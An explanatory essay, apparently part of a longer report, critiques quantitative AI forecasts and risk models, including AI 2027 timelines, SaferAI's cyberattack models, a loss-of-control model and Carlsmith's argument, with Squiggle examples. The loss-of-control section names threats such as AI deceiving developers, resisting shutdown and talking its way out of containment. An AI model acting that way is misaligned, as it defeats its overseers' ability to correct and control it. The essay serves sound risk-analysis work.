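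The simpler of the group's two methods starts from the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes with 80% reliability. This was 15 minutes at the start of the simulation. In some runs it doubled every 4.5 months. In about 40% of runs, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so the doublings took 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65 and so on. These times add up to 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, at which point the time horizon is infinite, whatever its starting value.

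The table shows how long each curve takes to reach a time horizon of 250 working hours, roughly the level one forecaster required. It leaves out the simulation's other adjustments.

| Starting time horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 206 months | 45 months |

Cutting the starting value by a factor of 60 billion delays the second curve by only 16 months. When a Reddit user set the starting value to 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation, the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035. But the forecasters had used a fixed number for the crucial 10%, while drawing many less important inputs from distributions.

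Past data couldn't determine the curve's shape either. Titotal found that two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, fitted the same 11 data points about equally well. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, when the other gave a time horizon of a few months. Six interpretations of the data, some of which ignored the older points, put the arrival of a superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. Titotal endorsed none of the six and didn't consider them equally likely.

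Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo replied in the comments. They agreed that a widely shared graph didn't represent their model's typical output, dropped one of their arguments for acceleration, and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They conceded that their choice of accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary, but found titotal's alternative less plausible. They also defended including factors for which they had little data, because they thought it important to make a best guess about every relevant one. They considered the model the least bad available and still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland added that someone who rejected the built-in acceleration but accepted the rest of the model should still put the chance above 10%. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, an outside commentator welcomed the critique but thought titotal sometimes demanded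 too close a match with past data.

The reply is a reasonable defence of publishing a speculative model, but the model's range still understates the uncertainty because it leaves out other curves that the evidence allows. Lifland partly allowed for this by adjusting his own estimate by hand. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* (2026), the two methods gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030 because the model might be flawed or missing factors.

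The forecasts have since moved in both directions. The milestones in the table differ, so not all the dates are comparable. AGI here means AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
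| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Lifland moved his AGI median to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model, and later to 2035 after early results from a replacement model. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By April, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

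In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged that disagreement about the time-horizon curve could lead to vastly different predictions. They added two other ways of predicting when an automated coder would arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which they took as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. But the methods differed only in how they set the amount of progress an automated coder requires. They shared the rest of the model, so their agreement couldn't reveal a mistake there.

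Less than three months later, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. A speed-up that large by November had a probability of less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their August model. They all now expect that, barring a deliberate slowdown, AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027.

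They don't yet know why the model was wrong. In the meantime, they ran several simple extrapolations alongside it, which mostly gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They also kept the old model and discarded every simulated future that didn't match the new estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. Discarding futures selects better inputs but doesn't change the equations, which may have caused the surprise.

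The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) points out that OpenAI's progress on a combined index of benchmarks roughly doubled its pace in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same one-off boost later, in which case AI research assistants need not have caused it. That would remove much of the evidence for a feedback loop that keeps accelerating progress. The 2027 date might not change much, because one of Lifland and colleagues' extrapolations assumes no further acceleration and still reaches the milestone by the end of that year. The forecast of how fast AI improves afterwards would change more.

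## What happens when AI risk models multiply many expert estimates?

People who forecast AI timelines can extrapolate from past benchmark scores, but there is far less data on the harm AI could do. Researchers who model that harm usually break a disaster into steps, ask experts to estimate each one and multiply the estimates. The result can have a narrow range even if every estimate is a guess, because high guesses cancel low ones in the simulation. It can also be far too low or too high if the experts err in the same direction on every step.

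### SaferAI's nine cyber models

In December 2025, SaferAI published one of the most detailed sets of such models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Its nine scenarios range from amateurs sending phishing emails to a leading state agency stealing secrets. Each model has SaferAI's usual four factors: attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage per success. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so the chance of success is itself a product of the probabilities of up to 14 steps. These steps, such as breaking into a network and moving from one machine to another, come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

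The team first estimated a baseline for attackers without useful AI, then estimated how AI would change each factor. Nobody has measured how much more damage criminals do with a given AI, so the team used scores on two benchmarks as indicators. Cybench is a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains 40 real vulnerabilities from programs that pay people to find flaws. Experts assumed that a particular task was the hardest an AI could reliably solve, then estimated, for example, a gang's chance of breaking into a small company with that AI's help.

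The model of ransomware attacks on small companies has ten factors and five levels of task difficulty, so each expert had to make 50 estimates in each of two rounds. SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. This model took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. For the other eight models, the team relied on five experts simulated by the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a human expert looked for implausible values.

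Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would catch mistakes in a baseline. They falsified three of 12 probabilities, along with the reasons for them, and gave all 12 to an expert to review. He objected to all three false ones. So he would probably notice a gross error, but the test doesn't show that the other nine were accurate.

### One expert at a time

In each run, the simulation picks an expert at random and draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions. For simplicity, suppose two experts each give a single number for every factor in the running cyberattack example.

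| Expert | Attempts | Chance of success | Damage per success | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 50 | 0.5% | $0.5m | $0.125m |
| Pessimist | 200 | 2% | $2m | $8m |

Sampling one expert at a time gives a loss of $8m in half the runs and a mean of about $4.1m. If the simulation instead picked an expert separately for each factor, only one run in eight would give $8m, and the mean would be about $2m. Most runs would combine the two experts' views into one that neither holds, such as that attackers are numerous but inept.

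SaferAI's method therefore keeps the dependence between estimates that arises because some experts are more pessimistic than others. It also accounts for dependence between the steps of an attack, because experts estimate each step assuming the previous one succeeded.

Drawing each of an expert's factors independently loses the dependence between that expert's errors, such as a tendency to overrate attackers at every step. Suppose each of ten factors has a 95th percentile twice its median. By the growth rule for products, the product's 95th percentile is about 9 times its median if the factors are independent, and about 21 times if every pair has a correlation of 0.1.

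The benchmark scores are another source of shared error. Nobody knows how well solving Cybench puzzles predicts success in real attacks. If it predicts success poorly, the estimates for all the factors that depend on Cybench are wrong in the same direction. Sampling those factors independently repeats the mistake of drawing a separate failure rate for each of several identical valves. Sampling among the nine experts also can't reveal a false belief that they all share.

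### Wider ranges as AI improves

SaferAI ran each model at three levels of AI capability: the baseline, the best AI of late 2025, and a hypothetical AI that could solve the hardest tasks in both benchmarks. The AI of late 2025 raised expected losses above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and the hypothetical AI raised them further. The spread of the estimates also grew in almost every model, and all four factors contributed similar amounts to it.

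That growth makes sense, since experts have seen what today's AI can do but have to guess about the rest. As the tasks got harder, the nine human experts disagreed more about the number of attackers and the damage, but their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same, perhaps because a probability can't go above 100%.

Not all the experts adjusted their ranges sensibly. An expert whose view is far from everyone else's has a reason to be less sure, so the team checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their best guess was farther from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. The correlation doesn't measure accuracy, because the whole group could be wrong.

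In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, expected losses fell below the baseline with the AI of late 2025. The rationale given by the simulated experts was that AI tools could hinder a skilled attacker. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, and this lowers the mean of a skewed factor even if the best guess stays the same. In the running example, with lognormal factors, changing each 95th percentile from five times the median to twice the median cuts the mean loss from $4.2m to $1.3m. Part of the apparent reduction in losses in those two scenarios may therefore come from overconfidence in the simulated experts' estimates.

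### Human and simulated experts

Human and simulated experts both estimated the probabilities and quantities in the model of ransomware attacks on small companies. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were all 70% lower, the expected loss would be 37 times smaller. In the full model, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

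The distributions also differed in shape. The human experts' distribution was so skewed that its mean lay above the 75th percentile, and its tail got heavier as AI improved. The simulated experts' uncertainty followed no clear pattern and was lowest for the AI of late 2025. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower risk for a harder task, although they had been told that an AI able to solve it could solve all the easier ones.

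The simulated experts gave much lower totals than the human experts in the only model where the two can be compared, and the other eight models rely on simulated experts. SaferAI acknowledges that the simulated experts' totals may be systematically too low. Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth, and SaferAI advises against using the exact figures for decisions.

Other simplifications raise or lower the estimates. The models hold defences constant, on the grounds that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders, and they assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI. Both assumptions raise the estimates. The models lower them by omitting entirely new kinds of attack and by setting to zero the "leak" term, which would allow for routes to success that nobody listed. The experts also gave ranges for average harm, but SaferAI doubts that people can intuitively allow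 for rare, enormous losses when estimating an average.

### Many narrow questions or one broad one?

In an online discussion of the models, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger questioned the value of so much detail. He guessed that experts would give better estimates if somebody described an AI to them and asked for the median annual damage. They could then account for things the formula leaves out. For example, a very profitable attack would attract many more attackers. If losses grew, defenders would spend more, and governments might step in. Defenders could also use AI to find the flaws in their own software before attackers do.

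SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier and agree more readily on the answers. They cited an elicitation textbook that points to three studies from 1988 to 1996 as evidence that breaking a question down improves estimates, but conceded that they didn't know whether the improvement remains after a model combines the answers. They also wanted to find which steps contribute most to the risk, so that defenders know where to spend money, and they couldn't learn that from a single overall estimate.

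Roger considered easier agreement a bad reason for asking narrow questions. Suppose two experts both give the middle values in the running example, but one also expects the follow-up attacks that double the average loss to $2m. The narrow questions would never uncover this disagreement, and the simulation would produce a narrow range from a formula that one expert rejects.

SaferAI answered that a broad question can hide disagreement too, because experts may be picturing different attacks. Its researchers would like to ask both kinds of question and use the broad answers to find where the detailed model is unrealistic, but they haven't had the time or the money. Asking both seems the best idea in the exchange, because one more question about the total adds little work for an expert already making 50 estimates, and a large gap between the answers would show that the formula or the expert's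 thinking is missing something.

The researchers gave a similar reason for leaving out copulas. Each copula needs extra parameters, which means more work for the experts, and badly estimated parameters might do more harm than good. The worry is fair, but leaving out the copula amounts to estimating every correlation as zero. An analyst can run the model with correlations of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 and report how much the result changes, without asking the experts for more estimates.

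### A narrow range for loss of control

A model in a June 2026 preprint gives a median probability of 12.8% that humans will lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% range of 11.3% to 14.4%. That range is very narrow for an event that has never happened. The author contrasts it with a survey in which experts' answers ran from 10% to 80%, and takes the narrowness as a sign of consistency and robustness.

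The model has six threats, such as AI that deceives its developers or resists being shut down. Each threat has two or three barriers that might stop it. For each pathway, the model multiplies the probability of the threat by the probability that each barrier fails. It then adds up the six pathway probabilities. Every input has a triangular distribution with a low, a middle and a high value. Here is the first pathway in full.

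| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI starts to improve itself explosively | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Containment fails | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Limits on computing power and model size fail | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Alignment techniques fail | 35% | 45% | 55% |
| **Probability of the pathway** | **0.5%** | **1.6%** | **3.9%** |

The same calculation for all six pathways gives totals of 4.3%, 12.4% and 30.1%. The published range is far narrower because the simulation draws 23 inputs independently. The table shows the results under other assumptions about dependence.

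| Treatment of the 23 inputs | Probability of losing control |
|---|---|
| Independent draws | about 11.1% to 14.8% (published: 11.3% to 14.4%) |
| One draw for each repeated barrier | about 10.7% to 15.2% |
| Correlation of 0.1 between every pair | about 10% to 16% |
| Perfect positive dependence | about 6.4% to 23.5% |
| Intervals | 4.3% to 30.1% |

Every row except the last gives a 90% range. The second row corrects a mistake in the simulation, which draws a new value for the same barrier in each pathway. Alignment techniques and limits on computing power each appear as barriers in three pathways, and monitoring and international governance each appear in two. If alignment techniques turn out to be weak, they will be weak in all three pathways, so the simulation should use one draw per barrier. This makes the range about a fifth wider.

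A more serious problem is that the inputs share their sources. The author took nearly all of them from the same handful of publications and surveys, and inferred many values that the sources don't state. For example, the 50% to 70% chance that containment fails comes partly from role-playing games in which one person plays an AI and tries to talk another into letting it out. If the author read these sources too optimistically for one barrier, they probably did the same for others. Assuming perfect dependence would go too far, but even a correlation of 0.1 makes the range about two-thirds wider than independent draws do.

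The paper's sensitivity analysis pointed to the same problem. With the barriers at their middle values, setting all six threats to their low values lowered the result to 8.2%, and setting them to their high values raised it to 17.9%. Both figures are well outside the published range.

Even 30.1% isn't a true upper limit, because multiplying the failure probabilities assumes that the barriers fail independently, and an AI clever enough to defeat one might defeat them all. In the first pathway, if the other barriers always failed whenever the limits on computing power did, the middle values would give 15% × 40%, or 6%, instead of 1.6%. The same assumption for every pathway gives a total of 37.7%. The author warns that correlated failures could make the true risk higher.

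The preprint's second result is an "expected severity" of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10. The formula for it includes multiplying by the roughly 13% probability that humans lose control. The author instead describes the result as the severity if humans do lose control, and concludes that emergency measures would work well in most cases. Without multiplying by that probability, the middle values give a severity of about 14. This is off the scale because the model adds up six consequences, so it's hard to say what the score means.

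### How six steps became 1.6%

Carlsmith's six-step model from 2021 is the best-known example of multiplying steps in AI risk. He assigned 65% to powerful, goal-directed AI becoming feasible by 2070, 80% to there being strong incentives to build it, and 40% to aligned versions being much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive. He then assigned 65% to deployed systems seeking power in harmful ways, 40% to them permanently disempowering nearly everyone, and 95% to this being an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

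In 2022 Froolow, the health economist who also simulated the timing of AI catastrophe, reworked Carlsmith's model in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. He surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts. They gave probabilities for six steps similar to Carlsmith's, assuming somebody builds such AI. His simulation then picked one answer at random for each step and multiplied the six, repeating this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and 7.6% were above 35%.

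His headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, you turn each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), average the logarithms of the odds and convert the result back to a probability. The ordinary average of 50% and 0.01% is about 25%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1%. A single low answer can make a product of six probabilities tiny, and high answers to the other steps can't offset it because no probability exceeds 100%. The 5,000 products therefore include many very small numbers, which pull the geometric mean down.

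Several readers objected that this is the wrong average. If there is a 7.6% chance that the risk is above 35%, then even if the risk is zero in every other case, the overall probability of catastrophe must be at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, which is already higher than 1.6%. The ordinary average of the 5,000 products was 9.65%.

The choice of average can change a decision. One reader gave the example of a bet that you win only if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair. The second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and you don't know which. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, which averages 25%. If the bet pays $80 when you win and costs $20 when you lose, you gain $5 on average by taking it. If you used the geometric mean of the odds instead, you would put the chance at 9% and turn the bet down.

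Froolow replied that there are good arguments for using the geometric mean to pool forecasts. The geometric mean may be right if several people have seen the same evidence and each gives an overall forecast. But in the essay, the 5,000 products represent possible worlds with different levels of risk, and the probability of an event across those worlds is the ordinary average of their risks.

Mixing answers from different people also lowered the estimate. Froolow calculated it with and without mixing after a reader asked about it. SaferAI, by contrast, samples one expert at a time.

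| How the six answers were combined | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed across people | 9.65% | 1.6% |

For a more extreme case, suppose one person gives each of six steps a 10% chance and another gives each step 99%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives risks of one in a million and about 94%, which average 47%. If the computer instead picks each step's answer at random from either person, the average risk falls to 2.6%, because the product exceeds 1% only when at least five of the six answers come from the second person. Froolow acknowledged that the method is very sensitive to correlated answers, but thought the correlations in his survey were too weak to change the conclusion.

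Froolow cared less about the 1.6% than about the distribution, especially the finding that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. The distribution is useful if we could learn through research whether we face a high or a low risk. Suppose one house in five has wiring with a 50% chance of causing a fire each year, and the rest have a 1% chance. An owner who can't check the wiring faces a risk of about 11%, but one who can check it should call an electrician before paying for expensive insurance. The finding about AI risk depends on a few very low answers, though. When Froolow dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean rose to about 7%.

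### Do long chains push estimates down?

Critics of multi-step models argue that adding steps lowers the result almost automatically. People are reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%, even when those are accurate. If six steps each have a true probability of 95%, there is a 74% chance that all six happen, but someone who cautiously says 80% for each gets 26%. People may also forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate a later one, even though the sixth step towards catastrophe is probably more likely once the first five have occurred. A chain also covers only one route to disaster, so its result leaves out the risk from other routes.

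Froolow's survey fits this. He also asked respondents for the overall probability directly, and their average answer was 23.2%. Multiplying each person's six answers and averaging the products the same way gave 2.3%, about a tenth as much. Froolow nevertheless describes the answers as consistent, because he compares the 23.2% with 18.7%, the product of the six average answers. For the self-described experts, the corresponding figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Averaging each step first hides the gap because it dilutes one person's very low answer to a step before the multiplication.

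The gap doesn't show which answer is better. Psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen. In a 1973 experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, people could bet on drawing one red marble from a bag where half the marbles were red, or on drawing seven in a row from a bag where 90% were red. Each marble was put back before the next draw. Most people chose the seven draws, although that bet had a 48% chance of winning and the single draw had a 50% chance. If people make the same mistake about AI, their direct estimates are too high, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps corrects them.

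Other experiments support the critics. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, including a branch for "all other problems", and asked what share of failures belonged to each branch. People who saw the full diagram assigned 7.8% to "all other problems". A second group saw a diagram with several major causes removed. They should have moved those causes' share to "all other problems", raising it to about 47%, but they assigned it only 14%. People mostly overlooked the missing causes, and they could also overlook routes to catastrophe that a risk model doesn't list.

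People also judge an outcome more likely when the ways it could happen are spelled out. In a 1994 study by Tversky and Koehler, people put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58%. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. Carlsmith's six steps spell out ways catastrophe might fail to happen, which could make safety seem more likely. The loss-of-control model from June 2026 spells out six ways catastrophe might happen, which could raise its total, and then lists barriers to each one, which could lower it.

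The direction of the bias therefore depends on how the modeller divides up the problem, and a chain doesn't necessarily underestimate the risk. When Froolow merged the six steps into four, the geometric mean barely changed, but he was merging answers that people had already given. A better test would put the four-step questions to one random group and the six-step questions to another, and ask a third what would have to go right to avoid a catastrophe. If the three groups' overall estimates were very different, some of the uncertainty would come from the wording of the questions, and a simulation based on a single set of answers would miss it.

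## What do Guesstimate, Squiggle and similar tools calculate?

A chain of estimates like Carlsmith's takes a few minutes to build in Guesstimate or Squiggle, two browser-based tools from the non-profit Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute. Guesstimate is a spreadsheet whose cells can hold ranges, and Squiggle is a small programming language for the same kind of estimate. Both run Monte Carlo simulations, and their results depend partly on assumptions the user did not enter.

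### What happens to "20 to 500"

Guesstimate's *Input Types* explains that a range typed into a cell, such as "20 to 500", can be treated as a normal, lognormal or uniform distribution. In the first two, 20 and 500 are the 5th and 95th percentiles. In a uniform distribution, they are the minimum and maximum. The table shows how this choice affects the cyberattack example if all three factors have the same type of distribution.

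| Shape | Median number of attempts | Mean yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 260 | $17.6m |
| Uniform | 260 | $17.6m |
| Lognormal | 100 | $4.2m |

The normal distribution is a poor choice here. It puts 3.7% of each factor's samples below zero, so about a tenth of the simulated losses are negative.

Squiggle gives every typed range the same shape. Squiggle's *Dist* describes "to" as shorthand for a lognormal distribution with its 5th and 95th percentiles at the two ends of the range, both of which must be positive. The user can't include a middle value in the range, and the median is always the square root of low times high. For "20 to 500", the median is √(20 × 500) = 100, which happens to match the expert's middle value. It would still be 100 if she had said 50.

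Lognormal distributions work badly for large probabilities because they can exceed 100%. SaferAI's baseline probability for running malicious code on a small company's machines had a 5th percentile of 20% and a 95th of 90%. If you typed that range into Squiggle, it would produce a lognormal distribution with about 3% of samples above 100%. Beta distributions avoid this, and both Squiggle and Guesstimate support them. In Guesstimate, typing "1 of 5" produces a beta distribution centred around 20%, and "200 of 1000" produces a much narrower one.

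Guesstimate then draws 5,000 samples for each uncertain cell, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Squiggle draws 1,000 by default, and users can change this number in the settings. To multiply two ranges, the software multiplies the first sample of one by the first sample of the other, the second by the second, and so on. The product is another list of the same length.

### The running example in Squiggle

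With damage in millions of dollars, the whole model takes four lines, and four more extract the results.

```
attempts = 20 to 500
chance = 0.002 to 0.05
damage = 0.2 to 5
loss = attempts * chance * damage

low = Dist.quantile(loss, 0.05)
high = Dist.quantile(loss, 0.95)
average = Dist.mean(loss)
chanceAbove25 = 1 - Dist.cdf(loss, 25)
```

These are the same lognormal factors as in the earlier simulation, so the answers are the same apart from sampling error. The 90% range is about $62,000 to $16.2m, the mean is $4.2m and the chance of a loss above $25m is 2.9%. With only 1,000 samples, the standard error is about $1.8m for the top of the range and $0.5m for the mean, so two people who run the code with different random seeds could easily report upper ends of $14m and $18m.

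The loss is still a long-run average. Guesstimate users can add random variation between years with a formula such as =poisson(attempts × chance), which draws a whole number of successful attacks. According to Guesstimate's *Distributions*, a function with sampled inputs draws one value for each input sample. About 39% of the simulated years would have no successful attack and no loss. But the cell mixes this variation with uncertainty about the factors, whereas two-loop sampling keeps the two separate.

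Anyone who copies the three ranges into another tool should check what the ends mean there, because with lognormal factors the same ranges give a different answer under each of the three definitions below. Squigglepy, a Python package modelled on Squiggle, also uses a 90% range. Probly, another small language for estimates, places the ends at the 10th and 90th percentiles. In Google's marketing software, *meridian.model.prior_distribution.lognormal_dist_from_range* puts 95% of the probability between the ends by default.

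| Probability between the ends | Tool | 90% range of yearly loss | Mean | Chance above $25m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Google | $96,000 to $10.4m | $2.7m | 1.2% |
| 90% | Squiggle, Squigglepy | $62,000 to $16.2m | $4.2m | 2.9% |
| 80% | Probly | $28,000 to $35.8m | $10.7m | 6.9% |

### Reusing a range and retyping it

Suppose an attack succeeds only if it gets past two copies of the same email filter. Each copy independently misses the same unknown share of attacks, between 0.2% and 5%. There are two ways to write this in Squiggle:

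```
miss = 0.002 to 0.05
reused = miss * miss
retyped = (0.002 to 0.05) * (0.002 to 0.05)
```

The second line squares each sample of the miss rate. The third line draws two separate sets of samples, so it often multiplies a high miss rate for one filter by a low one for the other. Reusing the variable gives a mean of about 680 attacks getting through per million, with a 90% range of 4 to 2,500. Retyping the range gives a mean of about 260, with a 90% range of 10 to 970. Retyping is right for two unrelated filters, but for two copies of one filter it repeats the mistake made with the two valves and with the barriers in the loss-of-control model.

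Squiggle hasn't always handled reused variables this way. The programming notes *FOLK WISDOM* describe an ambiguity in both Squiggle and Squigglepy. If a is "1 to 10" and b is 2 × a, then b/a should be exactly 2, but if the software samples a afresh each time, the answer has a 90% range of about 0.4 to 10. In *Does Squiggle treat multiple instances of the same variable as independent variables?*, a discussion among Squiggle's users and developers, one participant calls this part of the language confusing and explains that Squiggle keeps the link between a and b if it stores the distribution as samples, but not if it stores it as a formula or curve. Squiggle now stores samples by default, but a user who asks for a symbolic distribution can still lose the link. A quick test is to divide a variable by itself, which should give exactly 1.

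### How to enter a correlation

Reusing a variable is also the simplest way to make factors move together. In this version of the model, a shared multiplier raises or lowers all three factors at once:

```
shared = 0.32 to 3.12
attempts = shared * (32 to 312)
chance = shared * (0.0032 to 0.0312)
damage = shared * (0.32 to 3.12)
loss = attempts * chance * damage
```

Each factor keeps its original 90% range, because half of its variance on a log scale now comes from the shared multiplier and half from its own narrower range. The logarithms of any two factors now have a correlation of 0.5, and the 90% range of the loss widens to between $19,000 and $52m. Dividing one factor by the multiplier instead would make it fall as the others rise. In Guesstimate, two cells are correlated in the same way when both their formulas use the same third cell.

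Squiggle's truncate function can remove correlations between variables. It deletes the samples outside the chosen limits and refills the list by drawing at random from the rest, so the samples no longer line up with those of other variables. Truncating damage at $10m in this model would remove its correlation with the other two factors.

Some tools let users set correlations between inputs directly. Squigglepy has a function for this, and Analytica's *Multivariate distributions* describes one that gives a set of inputs the rank correlations the user chooses.

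### An interactive model of AI existential risk

Analytica is a commercial program that displays a model as a diagram, with arrows showing which variables affect which. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023) describes an Analytica model of Carlsmith's argument. Anyone can open the model in a browser. It has about 150 components, but its core is the product of six probabilities, each with a slider.

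Users can enter their own probabilities or choose those of the researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report for the funder Open Philanthropy. The reviewers' median risk estimate was 9.15%, but their estimates varied widely, and a few declined to give some of the numbers because they didn't accept how Carlsmith divided up the problem. Users can also replace each probability with a distribution as wide as the reviewers' disagreement. They can then add broader considerations, such as the poor record of past predictions of catastrophe, and choose how much weight to give these relative to the six steps. Participants in a later workshop wanted to weight the two equally, which would give the broader considerations more weight than the default does.

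Carlsmith's point estimates give a risk of 5%. The main finding is that as the developers widened the distributions around his six numbers, the median risk fell to about 0.75%, while the mean barely changed.

For example, suppose a catastrophe requires two steps. If each has a 50% chance, the risk is 25%. Now suppose each chance is either 10% or 90%, with equal probability and independently. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9%, but their mean is still 25%. If two safeguards must both work to prevent a catastrophe, the same change in their chances of working raises the median risk from 75% to 91% and leaves the mean at 75%. The developers conclude that being less sure of the inputs makes the world look safer or more dangerous only when risk is judged by the median, and that decisions should depend on the mean.

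They contrast this with the puzzle of why humanity has seen no sign of alien civilisations. Estimates of the number of civilisations also multiply uncertain factors, but the question there is how likely the number is to be below one, and wider distributions do raise that probability.

The stable mean depends on the inputs being independent, and the developers admit that the inputs probably aren't. Their model also fits a separate distribution to the reviewers' answers to each question, so it mixes different people's answers in a single run, as Froolow's did.

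The developers hope that such models will help people who disagree about AI. They cite a dispute over old oil platforms off the California coast, in which 20 of 22 organisations agreed on a plan after a model focused the discussion on specific assumptions. That is encouraging, but engineers know a lot about removing oil platforms. With AI, two people can use the sliders to find the step they disagree about, but there may be no data to settle the disagreement.

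### Estimates written by language models

Longterm Wiki's *Squiggle* describes SquiggleAI, a tool that turns a question in plain English into a Squiggle model of 100 to 500 lines, mainly using the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. SaferAI used the same language model for its simulated experts, which gave much lower quantities than human experts did. SquiggleAI's ranges could have a similar bias, which would be hard to find in a 300-line model.

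Coding errors are also easy to miss. In Longterm Wiki's short sample model of an AI safety project, a comment gives the median cost as $1m, but the code is lognormal(1e6, 1.5). Squiggle treats the first number as the logarithm of the median, so the median cost becomes e^1,000,000 dollars, which is too large for the computer to store. Running the model would expose this mistake immediately, but retyping a range instead of reusing a variable produces a plausible answer, so a reviewer has to look for that error.

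Squiggle's *Introduction* lists the language's limits, including likely "math bugs". Squiggle also can't do Bayesian inference, so an organisation that has counted its attack attempts has to use the count to update the range "20 to 500" elsewhere, then type in the new range.

### Tools that calculate bounds

Puffin, Gray and colleagues' prototype, starts from an existing Python program that uses ordinary numbers and finds the lines that set a value. The user states how uncertain each value is, using an interval, a probability distribution, a p-box, a confidence box or an everyday phrase. Puffin then writes a new program that carries the uncertainty through the calculation. Gray and colleagues suggest reading a count of 100 as 90 to 110, and "order 100" as 50 to 500.

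The cyberattack ranges can be entered as intervals using the same six numbers as the Squiggle model. If those numbers are hard limits, the result is the usual range of $8,000 to $125m.

The extra work comes later, for example when the original program contains the instruction "if the loss is above $5m, buy insurance". If the loss is between $8,000 and $125m, the comparison is neither true nor false, and Gray and colleagues' software returns what they call the "dunno interval". The programmer has to decide whether the program should buy insurance only when the whole interval is above $5m or when any part of it is. The user may also have to rewrite interval formulas that repeat a variable, which Squiggle doesn't require if the variable is named and stored as samples.

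Gray and colleagues list libraries for intervals, p-boxes or both in C++, Python, MATLAB, R and Julia. Users of the Python package pyuncertainnumber must also decide which calculation method is safe for their model. With p-boxes, users have to decide how to treat dependence too. A model with three factors takes almost no computing time, but one with twenty usually needs a shortcut that may no longer guarantee the bounds.

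### Which defaults narrow the result, and what to publish

Of these tools' defaults, treating every separately typed range as independent is the most likely to make the output range too narrow, especially in a model with many factors. Using few samples makes the results noisy but doesn't systematically narrow the output range.

The other weak point is treating "20 to 500" as a true 90% range, because experts are often overconfident. This is easy to test in Squiggle. Writing lognormal({p25: 20, p75: 500}) treats 20 and 500 as the 25th and 75th percentiles, and doing the same for the other two factors gives the earlier range of about $1,100 to $900m. Few authors would want to publish a range that wide, but those who publish $62,000 to $16.2m could at least report how much it depends on the experts being well calibrated.

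To let others rerun a model, its author should publish the code or cell formulas, the software version, the number of samples and the random seed. The version matters because the treatment of reused variables has changed. Readers also need the exact question the experts answered, since the code can't show whether an expert who said 500 meant a maximum or a 95th percentile. If there were several experts, the author should publish each one's answers separately, so that readers can compare sampling one expert at a time with mixing their answers. If a language model wrote the estimate, the author should name the model, include the prompt and say which ranges a person checked.
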